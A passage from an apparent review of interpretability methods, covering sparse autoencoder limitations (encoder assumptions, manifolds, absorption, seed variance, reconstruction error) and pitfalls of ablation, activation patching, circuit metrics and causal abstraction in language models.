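SAEs differ mainly in σ. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares three common choices, each applied to the list v = W_e h + b_e. *ReLU* replaces the negative entries of v with zero. *TopK* does the same but keeps only the k largest entries. *JumpReLU* keeps only the entries that exceed a threshold the SAE learns separately for each latent. If v is (3, −1, 0.5, 2), ReLU gives (3, 0, 0.5, 2). TopK with k = 2 gives (3, 0, 0, 2), and so does JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.

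Hindupur and colleagues showed that ReLU and TopK are both *projections*, meaning that each returns the point in a fixed set that is nearest to v. For ReLU, the set contains every list without negative entries. For TopK, the lists must also have at most k entries above zero. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a second projection, onto lists of zeros and ones, that switches each latent on or off. The designer fixes these sets before the SAE processes any activations. The sets limit the shape of the region in which a latent can be active, so a latent can match a concept only if the concept's activations fill a region of that shape.

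| Encoder | Where a latent can be active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | in a group of pyramids with their tips together | concepts lie at different angles and all have the same number of dimensions |

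To test the first assumption, Hindupur and colleagues generated clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. Clusters far from the origin could be separated from the rest by a straight line, but clusters close to it could not. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 only if a latent is active on every point of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a separable cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inseparable one, which is the score of a latent that is active on the whole concept and on two others of the same size. TopK SAEs scored about the same on both, and not very well on either.

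A second experiment used five clusters, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, in a 128-dimensional space. A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents, k, for every input, and its error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. For the six-dimensional cluster, this took a k of 8. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can use more latents for one concept than for another, and their error stayed below 20% on nearly all the clusters.

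Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, an encoder without these two weaknesses. It measures how far an activation lies from each of a set of learned landmarks, then converts the distances into latent values that add up to one, most of them zero. A latent is active only when the activation is near its landmark, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE scored an F1 of 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster. On activations from an image model, it had a latent with a perfect score for four of ten kinds of picture, including French horns and tench (a fish).

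The researchers built SpaDE around the two properties that their artificial data varied, so it was likely to succeed on that data. They do not claim that it is the best SAE. SpaDE assumes that concepts lie some distance apart, and it can split one concept among several latents. They tested it only on concepts that exclude one another. Their experiments are better evidence for the more general claim that two SAEs with different encoders can produce different lists of concepts from the same network.

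Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, worked out exactly when a ReLU latent can isolate a concept. A single latent can do so if and only if the smallest convex region containing all the concept's activations does not touch the smallest one containing all the other activations. Several latents firing together can isolate some concepts that one cannot, because each can exclude different activations. But if other activations lie inside the concept's own convex region, no number of ReLU latents can exclude them by firing together, so a wider SAE would not help. These results describe which latents could exist, but training may not find them.

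### Seven days on a circle

Weekdays on a circle meet this condition, because a straight line can cut off any one of the seven points. But a latent for each day is not the only way to describe them. Suppose a network stores the day of the week in two dimensions, with the days evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. If we number the days j = 0 to 6, day j lies at

(cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)).

Four latents can rebuild these points, with directions right, left, up and down. Their values are max(0, x), max(0, −x), max(0, y) and max(0, −y), where x and y are the point's coordinates. Day 1 lies at (0.62, 0.78), so "right" is 0.62 and "up" is 0.78, and together they rebuild the point exactly. Day 0 needs only one latent because it lies on an axis, while the other six days need two.

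Another way uses one latent for each day. Let d_j be the position of day j, and let its latent have the value

z_j = max(0, (d_j·h − 0.7) / 0.3)

with d_j as its decoder direction. On day j itself, d_j·h is 1, so the latent has the value 1 and rebuilds the point exactly. On the days before and after, d_j·h is only 0.62, so the latent stays at zero, and on the remaining days d_j·h is lower still.

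| | Four axis latents | Seven one-day latents |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of active latents | 1.86 | 1 |
| Average sum of latent values | 1.27 | 1 |

Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower loss under either version of the sparsity penalty. An SAE with enough spare latents will therefore tend to learn a separate latent for each of the seven days.

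A researcher who reads this list finds a latent for Monday, another for Tuesday, and so on. Each is correct and easy to name, but the list does not show that the days form a cycle. Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday on the circle, but all the days are equally far apart in the latent values. The sparsity penalty produced this result, and would have done so whether or not the network used the cycle.

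The circle is partly preserved in the decoder directions of the seven latents, which still point around it. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found a weekday cycle in GPT-2 by selecting a cluster of latents and examining their combined reconstruction. But someone who reads latents one at a time has no reason to look for a cycle.

Researchers often treat an overlap between two decoder directions as *interference*, an unwanted result of packing many concepts into few dimensions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, point out that overlaps can also carry meaning, as with weekdays. Their measure multiplies the overlap by how often two latents are active together and how strongly. For neighbouring one-day latents it would be zero, despite an overlap of 0.62, because they are never active together. They also show that the encoder influences which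 overlaps remain after training. If the encoder has to reuse the decoder's directions at a fixed length and has no constant term, training pushes the decoder directions of latents that are often active together towards right angles.

### Curved shapes in a real model

In this field, a *manifold* is a curved low-dimensional shape on which the values of a concept lie, such as the weekday circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They wrote sentence templates in which little varied except one concept, such as a person's age, a temperature, a colour or a day, and collected the activations from layer 19. The activations lay on smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together, and those for days formed a loop. When the team gradually moved an activation from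 the centre of the Wednesday activations to the centre of the Thursday ones, the model's next-word probabilities also changed gradually. The positions between two days therefore seem to be meaningful within the model, and a plain list of days would omit them.

The team distinguished three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In *capture*, one small group of latents rebuilds the whole manifold, and the same latents are active at every point.
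- In *shattering*, different latents cover different parts of the manifold and are hardly ever active together.
- In *dilution*, many latents cover overlapping parts, and no small group accounts for the whole.

The seven latents that each stand for one day are a clear case of shattering. The four axis latents are closer to capture, because the same small group represents all seven days.

To find out when each case occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points on a few of them. TopK SAEs with 512 latents came closest to capturing the manifolds when k was about 4. They shattered them at smaller k and diluted them at larger k. A researcher who chose a k of 20 would therefore get a different impression of the same data from one who chose 4, and neither could check the answer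 in a real network, where the manifolds aren't known in advance.

The team then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama's activations, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as the activations have entries, and kept only those that accounted for more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they picked the most useful latents one by one and measured how well the group rebuilt it. The fit levelled off only when the group was far larger than the manifold's dimension required, as dilution predicts. Single latents covered small patches of a manifold. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so fired once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. For weekdays, individual latents favoured individual days.

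These SAEs rebuilt the activations well, so they preserved the shapes, but spread them over many latents. The researchers had chosen the concepts and written templates to isolate them, much as an investigator chooses the labels for a probe. The result supports the claim that SAEs dilute these particular manifolds, but it doesn't show how much of what Llama represents lies on manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope.

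Their remedy is to regroup the latents after training. For each input, let s_i be +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. They fit a model from physics, the Ising model, to the patterns of activity:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ c_i s_i )

c_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall. J_ij measures the association between latents i and j that remains after the model controls for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together, as in capture, and negative if they exclude each other, as in shattering. Two latents with a strong J_ij of either sign probably belong to the same manifold.

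Bhalla and colleagues compared this with four other ways of grouping latents, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure, the chance that one latent is active when another is, separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder directions did not separate them. Once a group was known, though, its decoder directions gave the best picture of the shape. The test used only nine latents, but the method also recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias from an SAE when the relevant latents were not specified in advance. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the pattern, and would prefer a tool designed to find whole shapes from the start.

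### How the list changes with width

The width of an SAE can change the kind of description it produces, since the SAE in the weekday example could list the days only once it had seven spare latents. The best-known effect of width is *feature splitting*. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that a small SAE had one latent for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text. This splitting seems harmless, like an atlas showing provinces instead of countries.

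Leask and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs only add detail. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured whether the smaller one then rebuilt activations better or worse. If it did better, the latent had added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it did worse, the latent had duplicated something. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used a shortcut. A latent counted as new if its decoder direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

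Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 (43%) were new compared with the 768-latent SAE. One responded to the phrase "make sure" and had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the closest latent in the smaller SAE. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some information altogether. Across the whole range, a 128-fold increase in width cut the average error from 2.72 to 1.14, and the widest SAE still captured information that the next widest had missed.

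Larger SAEs also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape by activating two of them. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own latent and activate only one, which the sparsity penalty favours. A researcher would then find a latent for "blue square" but none for "blue". As with the weekdays, the larger set of latents is a worse guide to how the network is organised.

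To look for such combinations in GPT-2, the team trained a second SAE, which they called a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words that begin with a capital E. The latent for rugby included sport, Ireland, and words that begin with R. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

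Leask and colleagues conclude that no SAE width yields a canonical list of latents, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of parts that don't divide further. The evidence against completeness is strong, but the evidence that latents divide further is weaker, because the meta-SAE relies on the same sparsity assumption as the SAE it decomposes and would have described almost any set of directions as sums of a few others. It also explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. They do not claim that their meta-latents are the true units, and they recommend trying several widths and choosing one that suits the task.

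### Latents with holes in them

A reader can still trust latents after splitting, but not after *absorption*, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) was the first to name. Absorption happens when one concept always accompanies another, as "starts with S" accompanies the word "short". Let s be a direction for "starts with S" and t a direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is s + t. With one latent for each direction, two latents are active and their values add up to 2. But a single latent that points along s + t can rebuild the activation by itself, with a value of 1.41. The loss is therefore lower if the "starts with S" latent learns not to activate on "short".

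Chanin and colleagues first produced this in artificial data with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When they changed the data so that one concept occurred only with another, the latent for the broader concept stopped responding whenever the narrower concept was present. The latents for the other two concepts were unaffected.

They then looked for the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. In an early layer, one latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe found the first-letter information. A latent for "short" activated instead. This latent pointed only slightly in the probe's direction, with a cosine of 0.12, but its activation was about five times the main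 latent's usual value. Switching it off impaired the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from it, switching it off made hardly any difference.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably misses some cases, since it counts only those where the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent clearly replaces them. No latent matched the linear probe at detecting first letters.

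Reading the texts that most activate a latent will not reveal absorption, because all of them fit the latent's description. The exceptions are among the texts that do not activate it, which hardly anyone reads. This matters most for anyone who wants to use a latent as an alarm. A latent that seems to track deception could fail to activate on one kind of deception because a more specific latent has absorbed it.

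### Two seeds, two lists

Training starts from random values set by a number called the *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on a small language model, Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They then matched latents across the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both gave the same match, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

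Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unshared latents were hard to describe, but others were quite clear. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another SAE was unrelated.

The seed's effect depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. SAEs trained from different seeds had a smaller share of latents in common when they were wider or used more latents at a time, and a larger share when they were trained for longer. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found more than 90% of latents in common. Researchers can also overestimate agreement if the SAEs they compare started from the same seed. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that this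 was true of every SAE in Gemma Scope. Another team had matched latents between neighbouring layers of that collection, and the shared seed may partly explain its result.

A low overlap between two SAEs' latents does not prove that either list is wrong. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that two SAEs may divide the same manifold in different but equally valid ways, and simple geometry shows that they can. Suppose the values of a concept lie on a sphere. Six latents, two for each of three perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point exactly, and so can six latents on any other three perpendicular axes. We can rotate the axes so that each new direction has a cosine of only 0.67 with the nearest old one. Paulo and Belrose's rule would then count none of the latents as shared, although both sets describe the same sphere equally well.

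If this explains much of the disagreement, groups of latents from different seeds should match even where individual latents do not. The explanation applies less obviously to a latent for country names in court citations. Paulo and Belrose give a more general reason, which is that the loss has many local minima and the seed determines which one training reaches. Under either explanation, finding a concept in one SAE is weak evidence that the network divides its activations in exactly that way.

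### The part that SAEs do not rebuild

Every SAE leaves an error, h − ĥ, and some of this error seems to remain even in wider SAEs. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error in two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. If an SAE has no latent for some concept, that concept's contribution to the activation ends up in the error, and a linear formula should be able to predict it from h. The team fitted such formulas, which predicted roughly half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was even more predictable, and larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same passages of text as smaller ones.

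The predictable part shrank as SAEs became wider, as expected if it contains concepts that do not yet have a latent. In the middle layers, the remainder stayed about the same over a large range of widths, as long as the number of active latents did not change. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the remainder alone, but these SAEs fitted it less well and produced latents that were harder to interpret. The model predicts text less well when an SAE's approximation replaces the real activation, and the remainder causes a share of this damage in proportion to its size. Nobody knows what the remainder consists of, though it may include concepts that do not fit the sum-of-directions picture. A poor encoder seems to explain only a little of it, since using a slower method to find better latent values barely reduced the remainder.

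Standard SAEs also assume that the order of activations doesn't matter. The loss is a sum over single activations, so shuffling them would not change it. But the topic of a paragraph or the tone of a speaker usually lasts for many words, and nothing in the loss rewards a latent for staying active that long. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that takes order into account. Bhalla and colleagues say that such methods can recover more abstract features that persist over time.

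### Using an unreliable list

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list every feature in a model, which might let them verify statements such as "this model will never lie". Such verification would require the list to be complete and a latent to be inactive only when its concept was absent. The evidence on SAE width, feature absorption, random seeds and the remaining reconstruction error all counts against this.

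SAEs can be useful for exploration even if they don't provide a complete list of concepts. Kenny Peng and colleagues summed up the case for this use in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. A probe may work better for a known concept, as it did in the test with first letters, but an SAE can help with concepts that nobody has thought to label. When Bhalla and colleagues regrouped latents in Llama, they found a manifold that nobody had been looking for, which seems to track how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Researchers have also used SAEs to propose biological markers of Alzheimer's disease from a model trained on data on gene regulation.

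For this purpose, the differences between seeds are less of a problem and may even help, because each additional SAE adds some readable latents that the others lack. Each candidate still needs to be checked in another way, because an SAE can have over 100,000 latents, and the annotators in the BERT study sometimes found patterns even in random sentences.

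## Interventions: results that depend on how the network is disturbed

Researchers usually intervene on a network's internal states to check whether it uses what a probe or a latent has picked out. The intervention can put the network into a state it would never reach on its own, which makes the effect partly an artifact of the intervention. Experiments in older sciences often have the same problem.

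Hacking (1983), in *The creation of phenomena*, argued that scientists often create the phenomena that their theories then explain. One of his examples was the Hall effect. In 1879 Edwin Hall passed a current through gold leaf in a magnetic field and found a small voltage across the leaf, at right angles to the current. Hacking held that this effect did not exist, at least in a pure state, until people built apparatus for it, because when currents and magnetic fields meet in nature, other things are always happening too. In a review of Peter Galison's *How Experiments End*, Hacking (1990) found a similar idea in James Clerk Maxwell, who had described in 1876 how experimenters isolate their apparatus from disturbances.

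Hacking's claim is that experimenters create effects, not the things that produce them. *Did Hacking Convert?* quotes him as saying that he never thought of electrons as created, but did think this of the photoelectric effect, "in a pure state". Creating an effect also doesn't mean choosing the result. Hall decided to put gold in a magnetic field, but he couldn't choose the size or direction of the voltage.

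The French philosopher Gaston Bachelard had coined the word *phenomenotechnique* for a related idea in the early 1930s. *Per una genealogia della fenomenotecnica* explains it as producing new phenomena rather than simply observing. Bachelard put more weight on theory than Hacking did. He called instruments materialised theories and thought that theory marks every aspect of the phenomena they produce. An intervention on a network fits this description well, because the experimenter needs some theory of the network to decide which part to change and what to replace it with.

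Physicists can study the Hall effect for its own sake, but people who disturb a network usually want to know how it works undisturbed. They have to infer that from the effect they produce, and the inference can be wrong even when the effect is real and repeatable.

### Removing a part and putting it back

Language models are built mainly from *attention heads*, which move information from one word's position to another's, and *MLP layers*, which process each position separately. Each part adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which later parts take as input.

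In an *ablation*, the researcher runs the model on a prompt, runs it again while overwriting the output of one part, and compares the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes *activation patching* as a method with three runs. The first is a clean run on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", during which the researcher saves the activations. The second is a run on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted run but restores one part's activation from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part seems to matter for the answer. Researchers also patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, which amounts to an ablation.

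A researcher who overwrites part of a network must choose a value to put in its place. Suppose an attention head's output is 10 + s, where s is +1 or −1 depending on the prompt, and a later part works only if it receives at least 5.

- *Zero ablation* writes 0. It removes s, but it also removes the constant 10 and breaks the later part.
- *Mean ablation* writes the average over many prompts, here 10. It removes s and nothing else.
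- *Resample ablation* writes the head's output on another prompt, 9 or 11. The later part still works, but it may receive the wrong value of s, which can do more harm than none.

A researcher who used zeros would call this head essential even if nothing downstream ever used s.

She also has to choose how to measure the effect. She could use, for example, the probability of the right answer or the *logit difference*. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities, and the difference between the logits of two answers is the logarithm of the odds between them. A difference of 3.5 means the model gives one answer about 33 times the probability of the other.

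### When either part is enough

Even after these choices are made, removing a part and restoring it can give opposite answers. Suppose two parts, A and B, each output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| How the model combines A and B | Remove A from the clean run | Restore A to the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | output stays at 1 | output rises from 0 to 1 |
| Both are needed | output falls from 1 to 0 | output stays at 0 |
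| Each contributes half | output falls from 1 to 0.5 | output rises from 0 to 0.5 |

In the first row, someone who only removes parts will conclude that neither A nor B matters, and in the second, someone who only restores parts will conclude the same. The two tests agree only in the last row, where the contributions add up.

Removing A and B together would expose the redundancy, but the researcher has to think of testing that pair first. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 possible pairs and many more groups of three.

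Real models also contain a subtler kind of redundancy. If a sentence says that Mary and John visited a shop and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small can complete it with "Mary", a task called *indirect object identification*. Kevin Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that a few heads, the *name movers*, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated these, other heads that had been nearly idle began copying the name instead. The effect of removing a name mover therefore understates its normal role. Restoring activations helps distinguish this backup behaviour from ordinary redundancy, because copying in a backup head's activation from the clean run, where it was nearly idle, should do little. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar backup behaviour in larger language models in 2023.

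The second row of the table may explain part of a well-known result about where models store facts. Kevin Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at once and found that the effect peaked in the early middle layers. Zhang and Nanda restored the same layers one at a time and added up the effects. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, joint restoration gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums, and the peak for single layers was weak. The layers may depend on one another, as A and B do in the second row. Zhang and Nanda also suggest that restoring a whole window keeps corrupted information from passing between the layers inside it. Under either explanation, the peak comes from restoring a group of layers and shouldn't be credited to the middle layer alone.

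### How much a published circuit depends on the test

A *circuit*, in this line of work, is a set of parts that supposedly does most of the work on some task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for indirect object identification. To test it, they replaced the output of everything outside it with averages and measured

recovery = (logit difference of the circuit / logit difference of the full model) × 100.

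They got 87%, which suggested that the circuit was nearly complete.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes that another researcher might reasonably have made. Recovery was consistently lower when they ablated every word position instead of only those the circuit left out. Ablating with activations from other prompts instead of averages also lowered it, though not significantly in every version. Ablating the connections between parts instead of whole parts raised it substantially. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which ablated connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

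Measured recovery also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so recovery is 89%. But recovery on the separate prompts is 75% and 200%, which averages 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, where the circuit matches the model much better on average than on individual prompts. On a few prompts, recovery ran to tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model barely preferred either name and the divisor was close to zero.

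Even when someone knows exactly how a network works, there may be no answer to which ablation method gives the right circuit. Miller and colleagues studied tiny networks that a program called Tracr had compiled from written code. One network reports what share of the characters so far are x's. It has a connection that carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs to the circuit. Resample ablation substitutes an activation from another input, which contains the same positions, so the connection does not belong. An earlier study had tested three automatic search methods that used or approximated resample ablation, but had graded them against the circuit for zero ablation, and they seemed to fail. When they were graded against the circuit for resample ablation, all three could recover it perfectly.

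In the Tracr case, the two circuits are answers to different questions, so their disagreement is harmless as long as people say which question they asked. The GPT-2 results are more worrying. If a circuit's score can move from 87% to above 100% or below zero, the original 87% was weaker evidence than it looked. The seven published studies that Miller and colleagues compared used seven different methods, so their scores were not comparable.

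Zhang and Nanda found that how researchers corrupt a prompt can change which parts of the network seem important. They compared swapping a word for a similar one with adding random noise to the numbers that represent the word. In the experiments on stored facts, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping did. For indirect object identification, the two methods picked out different sets of heads. When the researchers corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, each method found at most one of the three name movers. When they instead corrupted the first mention and the other name, nearly every method found all three.

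Noise probably also damages more than the information it is meant to remove. The name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name on ordinary sentences, but with noise they gave the two names nearly equal attention, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers fully repaired the model's preference for the right name after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend word swaps, which keep the input close to the kind of text the model was trained on.

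They also advise against using probability as the measure, because it can't fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two heads that work against the right answer. In the word-swap experiment, the probability of the right name was already down to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, barely more than their 0.027 threshold for an unusual effect. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so they would have missed it with probability. They detected both heads with the logit difference, which has no such floor.

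Later researchers have tried to make the choice less arbitrary. In 2024 Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed *optimal ablation*, which replaces a part's output with whichever constant harms the model's performance least, so that the damage reflects lost information more than a badly chosen substitute. In 2025 Aaron Mueller and colleagues published MIB, a benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods under common rules, although a circuit that does well under one set of rules may still do badly under another. A result is more convincing when several kinds of ablation identify the same heads, for much the same reason that Hacking trusted structures seen through microscopes built on different principles.

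### A direction that works only when someone pushes it

Researchers who think that networks store concepts as directions can patch a single direction instead of a whole part. They often find the direction with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains it so that patching along it changes the output as desired. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work through a route the undisturbed network does not use.

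Their example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units,

h = (x, 0, x),

and its output is y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x. The first unit holds x but has no connection to the output. The second has a connection but is always 0. The third does the copying. Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x = 5. Patching only the third unit gives an output of 5, as it should. Patching only the first or only the second leaves the output at 1. But patching along the diagonal between the first two gives

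h = (3, 2, 1), so y = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch writes half of the difference in the first unit into the second unit, which the network never uses on ordinary inputs. The output makes this direction appear to store x just as well as the third unit does.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find two directions that encode which of the two names comes first, one in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant and one in the residual stream. An MLP layer in this model has 3,072 internal units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. In the table, a patch that removes 100% of the logit difference eliminates the model's preference for the right name, and a patch that removes more than 100% reverses it.

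| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

When Makelov and colleagues replaced the whole MLP layer, the change slightly helped the model give its usual answer. Replacing one direction inside the layer, however, removed nearly half of the model's preference for that answer. Part of this direction has no connection to the output and does nothing by itself, yet most of the effect vanished when the researchers left that part out. The same test barely reduced the effect of the direction in the residual stream. They concluded that the MLP direction was an *interpretability illusion* and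 that the residual stream direction was a real part of the mechanism.

The inventors of DAS were among those who disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) got nearly the same numbers for both locations but rejected the word "illusion". They pointed out that the test of dropping the disconnected part can also rule out good directions. They calculated that in the copying network, the third unit keeps only 20% of its effect, and the output reaches 1.8 instead of 5.

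That figure depends on a detail of scaling. Wu and colleagues did not stretch the remaining direction back to length 1, and with that correction the output is 5 after all. But the same correction gives 5 for the diagonal that Makelov and colleagues call illusory. Without the correction, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect and does better than the third unit. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues admit that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the axes can swap the diagonal and the third unit. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix numbers from different parts of the model.

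Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since the patch flipped only 4.2% of predictions. A logit difference can halve without changing the model's answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task and that three patches of this size together would flip the answer. The criticism seems harder to answer for their second experiment, in which they had trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may do no more than insert the answer from the other prompt, and only a test on new facts could show otherwise.

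Much of the dispute is about what people want from a direction. Wu and colleagues regard such a direction as a fact about the network's geometry that a good method ought to find. A normally unused route may work perfectly well for steering a model, but it is a poor explanation of what the model does by itself. The −8% result for the whole MLP layer strongly suggests that the layer wasn't passing on the order of the names. Anyone who reports a direction inside a part of a network can run the same check on the whole part, which takes little compute.

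### Matching any algorithm to almost any network

DAS belongs to a wider theory set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The theory offers interpretability researchers a common language, meant to keep them from telling "just-so" stories about models. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching state in the network always lead to the same answer. To find the matching state, a researcher applies an *alignment map* φ to an activation, swaps some of the resulting numbers for those from another input, and applies the inverse of φ to get back an ordinary activation. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

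DAS uses a linear φ, in effect a rotation. The theory itself allows any reversible map, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom empties it of content. With no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- the activation at every layer differs for every input, so no information about the input is lost;
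- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps of values that real inputs can produce, which are the swaps researchers normally use. Because an activation identifies its input, φ can recover the input, run the algorithm on it and write the algorithm's variables into separate slots. After the experimenter swaps a slot, the inverse map selects an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The map itself computes the algorithm, much as the large probes learned arbitrary labels, and the network could be computing something else entirely.

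A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried training some. They used small language models from the Pythia family and an algorithm for indirect object identification that first works out the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which had learned nothing and don't even satisfy the last condition. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

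An earlier finding also depended on using linear maps. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, linear maps matched the expected algorithm well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer.

Despite the theorem, a match can still be somewhat informative if the map is restricted, since a linear map can fail and often does. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task, as one would hope. But the restriction has to be justified, usually by the linear representation hypothesis. A researcher who assumes that hypothesis to make the method informative can't then count the method's success as independent support for it. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to read their result as favouring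 the hypothesis, but they could not justify this formally, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

Applying the maps to new material is a better test. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when all the names in the test set were new. A map that had captured how the model handles name order should work with any names. Running the same map on a random network also helps, as does reporting how complicated the map had to be. Simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, which seems to reflect something the model had learned. Even if a simple map passes all these tests, a different algorithm might pass them too.

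### What attribution graphs hold fixed

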